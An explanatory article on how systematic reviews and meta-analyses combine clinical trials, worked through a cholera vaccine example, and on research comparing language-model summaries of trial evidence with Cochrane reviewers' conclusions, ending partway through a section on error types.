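# Whether language models can synthesise medical studies, and why their summaries differ from expert reviews

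## How experts combine medical studies, and the task set for the model

Doctors rarely decide from a single study whether a treatment works. Several groups test the same drug or vaccine in different places and get different results. To judge the results together, researchers write a systematic review, which finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, is the best-known producer of these reviews. DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) estimated in *MS²* that a review takes one to two years, and found that reviews lag around eight years behind the studies they cite.

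A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text on request, can summarise a dozen studies in minutes. Researchers have therefore tested whether such models could write the conclusions of systematic reviews. The summaries read well, but even when the studies support every sentence, a summary may differ from what expert reviewers concluded from the same material. Explaining the difference requires knowing how reviewers get from a set of trials to a sentence such as "the vaccine probably reduces cases of cholera".

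### Trials, questions and risk ratios

Randomised controlled trials carry the most weight in a review of treatments. Investigators assign people at random to receive the treatment or to join a comparison group, which may get a placebo (an inert imitation), another treatment or nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them suggests that the treatment caused it. Sometimes investigators randomise whole clusters of people, such as neighbourhoods, instead of individuals. A trial report opens with an abstract, a summary of a few hundred words at most. The methods and tables are in the full text, which is often behind a publisher's paywall.

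Reviewers break a clinical question into four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). For example, the Cochrane review *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) examined, among other things, the effect of two doses of Shanchol, an oral vaccine. The population was healthy children and adults in places where cholera is endemic, the intervention was the two doses, the comparator was a placebo or no vaccine, and the outcome was cholera confirmed by stool culture.

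For an outcome that either happens or does not, reviewers usually express the effect as a risk ratio, the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. If 2 in 1,000 vaccinated people and 8 in 1,000 unvaccinated people catch cholera, the risk ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Vaccine researchers often subtract the ratio from 1 and report the result as effectiveness, here 75%. Neither number shows how common the disease is. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, the organisation's manual for reviewers. In their example, a risk ratio of 0.75 lowers a risk of 80% to 60%, but a risk of 20% only to 15%.

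A trial gives only an estimate, because different participants would have produced a somewhat different number. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate shows how precise it is. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers conventionally call the result not statistically significant.

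### Choosing and judging the trials

Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues searched five databases and two trial registers up to February 2023. They found 1,319 records, of which 493 were duplicates. Two reviewers separately screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 826 and discarded 798. They read the other 28 reports in full and kept 12, which described five trials with 462,754 participants.

Two of these trials tested two doses of Shanchol. One compared the vaccine with a placebo among 66,900 people in Kolkata, and neither participants nor staff knew who had received the vaccine. The other covered 267,270 people in 90 geographical clusters in Dhaka. Its control group received no placebo, so everyone knew who had been vaccinated.

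Reviewers next assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. The cholera reviewers used seven headings, including how the investigators randomised, who knew the allocation and how many participants dropped out. They judged the Kolkata trial at low risk on six headings and the Dhaka trial on four. Those four included blinding of participants, even though the Dhaka participants were not blinded. The reviewers accepted the investigators' argument that a separate analysis, of diarrhoea from a different bacterium, gave no sign that bias had produced the apparent protection. Other reviewers might well have judged the risk to be higher. The cholera reviewers also recorded concerns about other problems, including people moving between vaccinated and unvaccinated clusters during the study, which would tend to make the vaccine look less effective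 than it is.

### A meta-analysis, step by step

Meta-analysis is the step of a review that statistically combines the results of several studies into one pooled estimate. For cases of cholera within two years, the Kolkata trial had a risk ratio of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.30) and the Dhaka trial 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74). The review's pooled ratio, which anyone can reproduce from four published numbers, is 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81). *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reprints this calculation as a sample of the material behind MedEvidence, the paper's test of whether language models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviews.

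The calculation starts by converting the ratios to natural logarithms. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal effects in opposite directions, and their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, are equally far from zero. The log risk ratio is −1.43 for Kolkata and −0.60 for Dhaka. Their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, are 0.11 and 0.15. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the confidence interval. For Kolkata, this is −1.43 ± 0.22, which converts back to a risk ratio between 0.19 and 0.30.

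Each trial then needs a weight. The usual choice is the inverse of the variance, that is, 1 divided by the square of the standard error:

- Kolkata: 1 / 0.11² = 82.6, or 65% of the total
- Dhaka: 1 / 0.15² = 44.4, or 35% of the total

Dhaka gets the smaller weight even though it contributed more people to this analysis (104,542 against 63,998). When a disease is rare, a trial's precision depends more on the number of cases and, in a cluster trial, the clusters than on how many people enrolled. The weighted average is (82.6 × −1.43 + 44.4 × −0.60) / 127.1 = −1.14, which converts to a risk ratio of 0.32. Its standard error is 1 / √127.1 = 0.089, and the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.38.

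This fixed-effect result is not the one in the review. The usual fixed-effect interval assumes that both trials estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance. That seems unlikely here, since the Kolkata interval ends at 0.30 and the Dhaka interval begins at 0.41. Variation between results beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity. A standard test statistic for it, chi-squared, is 19.91 here, where chance alone would give about 1. I², the share of the variation that chance does not account for, is therefore (19.91 − 1) / 19.91, or 95%. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), another chapter of the Handbook, gives a rough guide that classes an I² of 75% or more as considerable heterogeneity, but warns that I² is very uncertain when there are few studies.

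A random-effects model treats the true effects in different places as draws from a distribution, rather than as a single value, and estimates the centre of that distribution. This requires the variance between trials, called Tau². With two trials, the simplest method is to halve the squared gap between the log ratios and subtract the average of the two squared standard errors: 0.83² / 2 − 0.0173 = 0.327. The reviewer adds Tau² to each trial's own variance and recalculates the weights.

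| | Fixed-effect | Random-effects |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, Kolkata | 0.0121 | 0.0121 + 0.327 = 0.339 |
| Variance, Dhaka | 0.0225 | 0.0225 + 0.327 = 0.350 |
| Weights, Kolkata and Dhaka | 65.0% and 35.0% | 50.8% and 49.2% |
| Pooled risk ratio | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.27 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| Vaccine effectiveness | 68% (62% to 73%) | 64% (19% to 84%) |

The variance between the trials is so much larger than the variance within them that the weights become almost equal. The central estimate barely changes, but the interval becomes much wider. A health ministry planning for the worst case would assume 62% protection under one model and 19% under the other.

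Neither model is simply correct, and Deeks and colleagues do not recommend one for every review. Many statisticians favour random effects because treatments seldom work equally well everywhere, while others defend the fixed-effect average as a summary that needs fewer assumptions. With only two trials, it is also hard to estimate the width of the distribution of effects. A correction that many statisticians prefer in larger meta-analyses replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 12.71 when there are two trials. For the cholera vaccine, it would widen the interval to roughly 0.002 to 70, which is useless given that both trials found clear protection. Deeks and colleagues regard such intervals as too wide and the conventional ones as probably too narrow, and advise reviewers with two or three studies to compare the methods. Reviewers may also choose not to pool results that are too far apart for an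 average to mean much.

The same two trials are consistent at one year. Their ratios are 0.55 (0.34 to 0.88) and 0.69 (0.48 to 1.00), I² is 0%, and both models give a pooled ratio of 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85). Vote counting, which judges by how many studies found a significant effect, would count one trial for the vaccine and one as undecided.

### The certainty of the evidence and its wording

A pooled estimate with its interval takes no account of bad blinding, missing data or unpublished trials. Cochrane reviewers therefore also rate the certainty of the evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that many guideline bodies share. They rate each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower it for any of five reasons, all of which Cochrane's *Assessing the quality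 of evidence and summarizing the findings* obliges them to consider:

- risk of bias in the trials
- inconsistency, meaning heterogeneity that nobody can explain
- indirectness, where the trials' participants, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision, where events are few or the interval is wide
- publication bias, where trials with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished

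Schünemann and colleagues give an example in which the evidence for one treatment has two certainty ratings, depending on the children's age. In children under five taking antibiotics, a high dose of probiotics has a risk ratio for diarrhoea of 0.41 (0.29 to 0.55). The certainty is moderate because many participants dropped out of the trials. In older children the risk ratio is 0.81, and its interval of 0.53 to 1.21 includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm. This imprecision lowers the certainty another level, to low.

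The cholera reviewers lowered the two-year Shanchol result by one level, to moderate, for inconsistency. They kept the rating for Dukoral, another oral vaccine, at high, although its two trials had risk ratios of 0.14 and 0.39 and an I² of 96%, slightly higher than Shanchol's. The trials of each vaccine all showed protection but differed in how much, so a reader could defend either rating, though it is harder to defend rating the two vaccines differently. GRADE lists what reviewers should consider, but they decide the rating themselves.

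*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives standard sentences for each rating, developed through workshops and a survey of 110 people who produce or use reviews. The sentences for a treatment X that reduces some outcome by a moderate amount are as follows.

| Certainty | What it means | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | X reduces the outcome |
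| Moderate | The true effect is likely to be close, but may be substantially different | X probably (or likely) reduces the outcome |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | X may reduce the outcome, or: the evidence suggests X reduces it |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X |

Other words express the size of the effect: "a large reduction", "reduces slightly", "little to no difference". Certainty and size are separate, so a summary can get one right and the other wrong. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a review of free cataract surgery, in which waiving the fee nearly doubled uptake (risk ratio 1.94), but the certainty was low. A reviewer who wrote only that free surgery increases uptake would mislead the reader. Even with this vocabulary, some respondents complained that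 "may" could equally mean "may not".

Reviewers do not always follow this scheme, either. It calls for "probably" in the two-year finding for Shanchol, but Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues wrote that two doses "reduces" cases and put "moderate-certainty evidence" in brackets after the figures. The full sentence still tells readers how certain the evidence is, but anyone who compares only the verbs will think the claim is stronger than it is.

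### What the model has to produce

The abstract of a Cochrane review ends with a short paragraph headed "Authors' conclusions". In the usual summarisation task, a model receives the abstracts or full texts of the trials in a review, often with the review's question, and writes a paragraph of this kind, which is compared with the reviewers' own. The model does not search for or screen studies, because it receives the trials that the reviewers selected. It does not usually receive the pooled estimate, the assessments of bias or the certainty ratings, so it must work them out from the trial reports or do without them.

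The cholera review shows how much selection and outside knowledge such a paragraph can involve. Its conclusions cover two doses of Dukoral at two years, two doses of Shanchol at five years and a single dose of Shanchol at two years. They leave out the two-year result for two doses of Shanchol, which the reviewers had marked down. They also apply the Shanchol findings to Euvichol, a vaccine with the same formula, because the two provoke comparable immune responses. None of the five trials tested Euvichol, so this step depends on outside knowledge.

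Serious research on the task began with neural models that learned from pairs of inputs and finished summaries. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the abstracts of the included trials. The summaries were fluent and relevant but often contained factual errors. Accuracy improved modestly when the researchers marked the passages reporting the main findings and gave more emphasis to large, high-quality trials, roughly as reviewers do when they weight studies and assess bias.

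DeYoung and colleagues built a much larger collection in the same year, with about 20,000 reviews of many kinds, not only Cochrane's, and 470,000 studies. They used a classifier to pick out the sentences in each review's abstract that state its background and its overall finding. The model received the background and the study abstracts and had to produce the finding. They left clinical recommendations out of the task because they thought it unwise to have a model generate them. Their system, built on the language model BART, wrote fluent text that matched the review's direction of effect (increase, decrease or no change) about half the time. When another program labelled the direction of each finding, the labels for individual studies matched those for the review in only 53.8% of cases.

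Most researchers now put the studies into the prompt of a general language model instead of training a special one. They include the question, and sometimes instructions on how to weigh evidence, and ask for a conclusion. Some ask for a paragraph and others for a choice from a fixed list of answers, which is easier to mark. Commercial tools such as Deep Research, Elicit and OpenEvidence also search for the studies. Polzak and colleagues point out that many systems still work from abstracts alone, because publishers' licences restrict access to the full texts. For the two cholera trials, such a system could judge the missing placebo in Dhaka and the movement of people between its clusters only from what the abstracts mentioned in a few hundred words.

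## Supported by the studies or in agreement with the experts: the difference in theory

A reader can check a model's conclusion against the trials it came from or against the conclusion that expert reviewers drew from the same trials. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, asked medically trained raters to do both for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The raters judged that the trials supported most of the summaries, but that fewer than half of the summaries agreed with the experts.

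### Two definitions and four combinations

A summary is supported if each of its statements is backed by at least one of the studies the model received. It agrees with the reference conclusion, which the reviewers wrote, if it gives the same finding with the same direction and certainty.

A summary is supported if the studies back each of its statements, so leaving something out never makes it unsupported. A summary of ten trials can describe only the two favourable ones and still be supported. Agreement with the experts depends on the summary as a whole, and omitting one trial can be enough to make the summary disagree with them.

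Suppose a model receives three trials of a nasal spray meant to prevent influenza in care homes. Two are small and unblinded, and in each the spray group had significantly fewer cases. The third is blinded and ten times as large, and cases were almost equally common in both groups. Expert reviewers give most weight to the large trial and conclude that the spray probably makes little or no difference. The model could write any of the following summaries.

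| | Agrees with the reviewers | Does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The spray probably makes little or no difference." The large trial backs this. | "The spray reduces cases of influenza." Both small trials back this. |
| Not supported | "Across five trials, the spray probably made little or no difference." There were only three trials. | "The spray increases cases of influenza." No trial backs this. |

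The summary in the top right corner, which disagrees with the experts, is the dangerous one, because a careful reader who checks its sources will find that they support it. Summaries in the bottom left corner are not all lucky mistakes. The cholera reviewers, for example, applied their findings on Shanchol to Euvichol, a vaccine that none of their trials had tested. A model that did the same would agree with them without support from its inputs.

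The definition of support, taken literally, is also too strict for a synthesis. No single trial contains a pooled estimate or can justify the word "probably", which describes the evidence as a whole. Shaib and colleagues allowed for this by asking raters whether a summary was "supported by putting together the given summaries of the individual articles". Under that wording, a correctly pooled result counts as supported.

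### Two trials that each miss significance

In the spray example, the reviewers had to decide which trials deserved more trust. Even when the trials are equally good and have the same result, a summary can be supported by the studies but disagree with the experts, or the reverse. Suppose two trials of a drug to prevent stroke are equal in size and quality, and each has a risk ratio of 0.75 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.02. Both intervals include 1, so neither result is statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from 1 if the drug did nothing, is 0.07 in each trial.

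The calculation follows the same steps as for the cholera vaccine. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.158. The two trials have identical results, so the pooled logarithm is also −0.288, and the fixed-effect and random-effects models give the same answer. The pooled standard error is smaller, at 0.158 / √2 = 0.111. The interval is therefore −0.288 ± 0.218, which converts to a risk ratio between 0.60 and 0.93, and the p-value falls to 0.01.

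If a model writes "Neither trial found a significant difference", both trials support the sentence. But most readers would take it to mean that the drug does not work, when the two trials together are fairly good evidence that it does. "The trials found no difference" would be worse, and neither trial supports it, because the risk of stroke was a quarter lower in the treated group of each.

The first sentence is a case of vote counting by significance. In the Cochrane Handbook chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this method unacceptable. It treats a trial too small to settle the question as one that found no benefit. They cite a 1998 result by the statisticians Hedges and Vevea that, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate, vote counting becomes less likely to detect a real effect as studies accumulate.

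If the stroke drug's true risk ratio is 0.75, a trial of this size has about a 45% chance of reaching significance. Two such trials will both reach it only 20% of the time, but their pooled result will do so 73% of the time. The chance that most trials are significant falls from about 31% with 21 trials to about 14% with 101, because the share of significant trials settles near 45%. A meta-analysis of the 21 trials would almost always detect the effect.

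Reviewers may count the directions of effects instead of significant results when the trial reports allow no better method. Here both trials favour the drug, which would happen a quarter of the time if the drug did nothing. McKenzie and Brennan also point out that authors often count votes without recognising it as a method, in phrases such as "most studies found". Language models learn from texts full of such phrases, so they may well write the same way.

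A model can pool the stroke trials correctly and still disagree with the reviewers. If strokes are uncommon and the groups are the same size, intervals of this width imply about 165 strokes in each trial, or 330 in all. Reviewers check whether the evidence contains as much information as one adequately powered trial would, and Schünemann and colleagues mention 400 events as a rule of thumb. A reviewer who applied it could lower the certainty to moderate and write that the drug "probably reduces" strokes. A model that wrote "reduces" would agree with the reviewer about the direction of the effect but overstate its certainty.

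### The summary as a weighted mean

In a paper published two years after *MS²*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, put the idea of synthesis into a formula. They treat reviews of a film and trials of a treatment as the same kind of problem. Each document has a hidden value, z, which its text conveys without necessarily stating it as a number. For a film review, z is how favourable the critic was. For a trial report, it is the effect of the treatment. The summary should convey a single value that combines those of the *n* documents, and DeYoung and colleagues assume that this is a weighted mean:

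z = (α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ) / n

The weight α sets how much each document counts, and the weights average 1. Inverse-variance meta-analysis is a special case of this formula. For two doses of Shanchol at two years, the fixed-effect weights of 65% and 35% correspond to α = 1.30 for Kolkata and 0.70 for Dhaka, and the formula gives the same pooled logarithm as before, −1.14. Under the random-effects model, the values of α are 1.02 and 0.98.

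A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the inputs should not change the value that the summary conveys. Adding or removing documents with high or low values does change the sum, so the summary should also change by the right amount. DeYoung and colleagues tested both requirements. They shuffled the inputs up to a hundred times, and they deleted growing shares of a film's positive or negative reviews. For the medical reviews, they removed trials until the result of the meta-analysis flipped between significant and not significant. The summarisation models they tested were too sensitive to the order of the inputs and not sensitive enough to which documents were included.

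The stroke trials show a weakness in the formula, which has no term for the standard error. If z is the logarithm of the risk ratio, the mean of the two trials is −0.288, the same as each trial alone, because pooling changed only the standard error. If z is instead a yes-or-no label for significance, both trials are labelled no, so the formula gives no, while the meta-analysis gives yes. DeYoung and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their tests on trials by taking the correct answer from the published meta-analysis. However, the remedy they propose has the same problem. A model writes several candidate summaries, and the procedure keeps one that matches the expected result, which they estimate for trials by a majority vote of the inputs. For the two stroke trials, this procedure would select a summary reporting no significant effect.

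A mean also hides disagreement. DeYoung and colleagues accept that when half the critics love a film and the other half hate it, a good summary would mention the split as well as the average. The stakes are higher with trials. McKenzie and Brennan warn that the average can mislead if a treatment helps in some places and harms in others.

The formula also leaves out some considerations, such as flaws that all the trials share, which no set of weights can repair. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of surgery for a slipped disc in the lower back, where the evidence on symptoms after a year or more came from one trial. The people enrolling patients could have known which group the next patient would join, and the surgeons, who knew which patients had been operated on, rated the results themselves on a crude scale. With only one trial, the weighted mean is that trial's result. The reviewers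 were uncertain whether surgery helped.

Indirectness raises a similar difficulty. Averaging trials that compared either drug A or drug B with a placebo does not show whether A works better than B. An average also does not show how well a treatment works in the general population if nearly all the participants had diabetes.

Studies can also be missing. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, presents a tool for judging the risk of bias from results that investigators left unpublished because of their p-value, size or direction. Suppose a third stroke trial of the same size had a risk ratio of 1.10 and its sponsor never published it. Adding it to the other two would change the fixed-effect result from 0.75 (0.60 to 0.93) to 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02), which is not statistically significant. A model that pooled the two published trials correctly would still give an overconfident result, and nothing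 in its inputs would reveal this.

Shuffling the inputs is still a fair test despite these objections, because neither bias nor a missing trial depends on the order in which someone reads the reports. Tests that remove studies need more care, because removing a badly run trial may raise certainty in the evidence without changing the mean.

### Six explanations of the gap

In one example from Shaib and colleagues, GPT-3 summarised reports of three placebo-controlled trials of felbamate, an epilepsy drug. The trials tested it as an addition to other drugs for people whose seizures start in one part of the brain and resist treatment. Two concluded that felbamate was effective and safe. The third, with 28 patients, found no significant reduction in seizures, but its investigators saw signs of a strong effect once they allowed for lower levels of carbamazepine, another epilepsy drug. GPT-3 wrote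 that the evidence suggests felbamate is an effective and safe add-on. The Cochrane reviewers cited flaws in the trials' methods, their small number and their differing outcome measures, and found "no reliable evidence to support the use of felbamate". At least six explanations could account for this kind of difference, and each leads to a different prediction.

The model may repeat statements from its inputs instead of combining them. Two of the felbamate reports called the drug effective and safe, and so did the summary. Shaib and colleagues found that GPT-3 often copied sentences almost word for word, and suggested this as a possible cause of the gap between its summaries and expert reviews. If they are right, the gap should be widest where the pooled result differs from the individual trials' results, and should nearly disappear where all the trials agree. Adding the second stroke trial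 to the first should also leave the model's conclusion unchanged.

**Wrong weights.** The model may combine the studies but count a small trial as much as a large one, or give more weight to whichever report comes first. Its conclusion would then respond to an added trial, but not to an exchange of participant numbers between a large and a small trial. Giving the model the correct weights would bring its conclusion into line with the expert review. In Shaib and colleagues' test, GPT-3 may have lacked the information to weigh the studies. It could not take in many abstracts at once, so it first summarised each one and then combined the summaries. Raters found that 41 of 100 single-trial summaries made with the same prompt omitted the number of participants. Wrong weights cannot explain a mistake about the two stroke trials, though, because their mean is the same whatever the weights.

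A model can get the direction of an effect right without accounting for how weak the evidence is. Trial reports tend to end with the investigators' confident conclusions, and none of them includes a rating of the evidence as a whole. If this explanation is right, summaries should match reviewers on direction much more often than on hedging, the gap should grow as certainty falls, and supplying the GRADE ratings should mostly remove it. The felbamate summary fits this pattern well.

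Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, consider the loss a matter of principle. They argue that judging evidence means taking part in an institution with shared norms and accepting responsibility for the verdict, and that current general-purpose models do neither. To support this, they tested three models on two clinical topics, including a request to pool five trials, and found uneven methods and some wrong numbers. Two topics are too few to tell a limit of principle from the shortcomings of particular models. Cochrane also requires reviewers to justify and document each GRADE rating, so at least part of the judgement is written down, where a model could learn it and a reader could check it. Qi and Pan's argument about responsibility is stronger, because giving a correct rating does not make a model responsible for it.

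The reviewers may have had information that the model lacked. The felbamate reviewers complained of "methodological deficiencies", while the reports given to the model described the trials as randomised or double-blind. If this explains the gap, it should shrink when the model receives full texts, and human experts working from the same abstracts should miss the reviewers' conclusion about as often as the model does.

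Polzak and colleagues tried to remove this cause when they built their benchmark. They kept a question only if at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis came from studies whose available text gave numbers for both groups and a statistical comparison. Most of the questions they discarded concerned outcomes that the abstracts omitted or mentioned without clear statistics. Under this rule a model can probably find the effect, but the text may not describe how the investigators concealed the allocation or how many patients dropped out. Up to a quarter of the weight can also come from studies whose text lacks the required numbers or comparison.

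A model has usually read about a treatment before it receives the trials, and may have read the review itself. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 60–70% of questions from Cochrane reviews and narrative guidelines correctly, and retrieved sources improved their accuracy. Remembering the review makes a model look better at synthesis than it is, but a drug's general reputation may also outweigh the trials in the prompt. If a model relies on this prior knowledge, its conclusion should barely change when researchers alter the trial results, but should change when they replace the drug's name with an invented one.

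If models succeed by remembering reviews, they should do worse on reviews published after their training. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 50 reviews, ten of which appeared after its release. It did no worse on those ten, but they warn that ten is too few to settle the matter. DeYoung and colleagues suggest memorisation as a possible reason performance dropped when they altered the inputs.

A model's summary may be reasonable but marked wrong because the reference or the scoring is faulty. Wallace and colleagues found that their raters disagreed most often over references that reported a lack of reliable evidence but hinted at a benefit. In scoring, Polzak and colleagues gave the same label, "no difference", to reviews that reported no difference and to reviews that reported no *significant* difference, although the stroke trials show how much these two findings can differ.

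The programs that score summaries also make errors. In one review that DeYoung and colleagues reproduce, the meta-analysis found a significant benefit of ibuprofen for children with migraine, and the reviewers wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials "appears" to show an improvement. The program that the researchers used to classify conclusions labelled this text as reporting no significant difference. If scoring is the main cause of the differences between model summaries and expert reviews, a second team of experts should fail the test about as often as the model does, and the failures should cluster where the evidence is borderline.

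### Does disagreement show that the model did not synthesise?

Shaib and colleagues inferred from their results that expert summaries require a level of synthesis that GPT-3 did not reach. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The studies support the summary.
2. The summary does not agree with the reference conclusion.
3. The reference conclusion is what a correct synthesis of those studies yields.
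4. A model that had synthesised the studies would have reached that conclusion.

Therefore the model did not synthesise them.

If the studies support a summary, its disagreement with the experts is unlikely to come from invented facts. But a fully supported summary can still merely repeat findings, weigh them wrongly or leave out how certain they are. In Shaib and colleagues' test, supported summaries could still contain invented facts, because raters compared the final text with GPT-3's own summaries of the abstracts. If GPT-3 made an error while summarising an abstract and repeated it in the final text, the raters would have counted it as supported.

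The raters did not always agree on whether a summary disagreed with its reference. Their average kappa was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To compare the strength of the two conclusions, they also rated each on a scale of four answers, from not enough evidence, through marginal or insignificant benefit, to "substantively helpful". This scale combines certainty and size of effect, so a large effect with low certainty, like that of free cataract surgery on uptake, has no natural place on it. The scale also has no answer for a harmful treatment.

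The weakest premise is that the expert review is the right reference. If the reviewers read full reports, wrote to investigators or suspected unpublished trials, a correct synthesis of the supplied texts is not the same as a correct review of the evidence. Another competent team might also have reached a different conclusion from the same material. A summariser given only the three felbamate reports could hardly have found most of the flaws that decided the reviewers' verdict, although it could have noticed that there were few trials and that one had 28 patients.

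The last premise depends on what "synthesise" means. In a modest sense, a model synthesises studies if its conclusion depends sensibly on all of them jointly. In a demanding sense, it must also judge the evidence as Cochrane reviewers would. If a model had the same information as the reviewers and disagreed with them, that is evidence that it did not synthesise the studies in the demanding sense, but it may still have done so in the modest sense. For example, a model that pooled the two stroke trials and wrote "reduces" where the reviewers wrote "probably reduces" has clearly combined the trials.

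Agreement with the expert review doesn't prove that the model synthesised the studies either. When ten trials all show the same benefit, a model can match the reviewers by copying the result of any one trial or by remembering the review.

Changing the studies a model is given can show more about whether it combines them than comparing its summaries with expert reviews can. Researchers could give a model one of the stroke trials under an invented drug name, then both trials, and ask for a conclusion each time. The second trial's report contains no finding that the first lacks, but the right conclusion changes from an uncertain benefit to a probable one when both are included. Researchers can calculate the correct pooled result without an expert reference, and the invented name prevents the model from relying on its memory of the real drug. A model whose conclusion stays the same has not combined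 the trials, even if its summaries of real reviews often match the experts'.

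## What expert readers found in generated summaries

Most of what researchers know about the gap between supported summaries and expert conclusions began with people comparing the two. Shaib and colleagues posed the question in their study, and later researchers changed the models, source material and readers.

### Fifty Cochrane reviews and three raters

For each of 50 Cochrane reviews, Shaib and colleagues collected the title, the abstracts of the included trials and the reviewers' conclusion. In 41% of the reviews, the abstracts were too long for GPT-3 to process at once, so the researchers used a two-step procedure. First, they gave GPT-3 each abstract with the instruction "Summarize the above." Then they gave it all its summaries together, followed by the question "What does the above evidence conclude about" and the title of the review. They also tried prompts such as "Synthesize the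 above." They did not ask about the size or quality of the trials, or the certainty of the evidence, in any of the prompts they list.

Three freelancers with medical training each rated all 50 summaries, spending ten to fifteen minutes per summary. They highlighted passages that disagreed with the reviewers' conclusion, and used a four-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether the summary was supported and whether it agreed with the reviewers. They also rated how strongly the summary and the reviewers' conclusion each favoured the treatment.

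The raters found most summaries supported, but fewer than half of the summaries agreed with the reviewers. With 50 reviews, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from a third to somewhat more than half. Either way, GPT-3 did much worse than it did with single trials. When it summarised 100 individual trial reports, three other raters judged most of the summaries coherent, useful and accurate about the key results. The faults they found were mostly minor, and more often omissions than errors.

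Most of GPT-3's summaries reported at least a marginal benefit of the treatment, and they did so more often than the reviewers. In a review of devices for reconnecting severed nerves in the arm and hand, the reviewers did not support using the devices over standard repair, because the trials differed too much in their patients, injuries and outcomes for reliable comparison. GPT-3's summary described the devices as a "safe and effective option". Its summaries could also be too definite that a treatment did not work. The summary on steroids given around the time of embryo transfer in fertility treatment reported no significant benefit, whereas the reviewers had found insufficient evidence that steroids influenced the outcome. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt did not seem to help. With five, GPT-3's summary still described felbamate as effective and safe, although it added that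 further studies were needed to confirm one of the findings.

Much of the text came straight from the inputs. The researchers counted a sentence as copied if it scored at least 30 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. By this count, over 70% of the summaries had copied at least a quarter of their sentences. One asthma trial report used the words "This study suggests" to introduce its conclusion that increasing the dose of inhaled steroids at the start of an attack is ineffective. GPT-3 reproduced the sentence almost unchanged, but began it with "The evidence suggests". A rater would find the sentence supported, although the new opening presents one trial's result as the conclusion of all the trials.

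The raters checked support only against GPT-3's own summaries of the abstracts, so they could have missed serious mistakes. In another pair of sentences that the researchers print as an example of copying, the abstract reported that after pregnant women received betamethasone, a steroid, fetal body movements fell by 49% and breathing movements by 85%. GPT-3 gave the same figures for dexamethasone, a different steroid, and called the reductions a "greater beneficial effect", although doctors usually treat reduced fetal movement as a warning sign. If the mix-up happened when GPT-3 summarised the abstract, the raters could not have seen it. The figure for supported summaries is therefore an upper limit on how many were faithful to the trials.

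### Summaries of finished reviews

A few months later, *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, on an easier task than combining trials. The models had to summarise the abstract of a Cochrane review in four sentences. In one version of the test, they received the whole abstract except the authors' conclusions, and in another, only the objectives and main results. The reviewers had already selected, weighed and usually pooled the trials, so the models could make errors only in reporting the synthesis.

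The 53 reviews covered six fields, including kidney disease, skin disorders and heart failure. One specialist in each field read the abstract and four summaries in random order. Models wrote three of the summaries, and the fourth was the reviewers' own conclusion. The specialists rated each summary on five-point scales for coherence, consistency with the abstract, completeness and potential for harm, and explained any low score. The researchers sorted these explanations into types of error.

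| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary reverses a finding | Antipsychotics described as effective for psychosis in dementia, where the review found a negligible effect |
| Certainty illusion | The summary conveys too much or too little confidence | Moderate-certainty evidence of harm presented as low-quality |
| Fabrication | A statement has no basis in the abstract | Exercise for neck pain said to improve satisfaction and quality of life, which the abstract does not mention |
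| Wrong attribute | A detail is added, dropped or changed | Four trials reported instead of two |

ChatGPT did best when it received only the objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of those summaries contained factual inconsistencies, and fewer than 10% were potentially harmful. It made more errors and missed more of the important points when it received the full abstract, even though that added only a few hundred words. None of its summaries contained a fabricated statement. Most of the potential harm came from misinterpretations and omissions.

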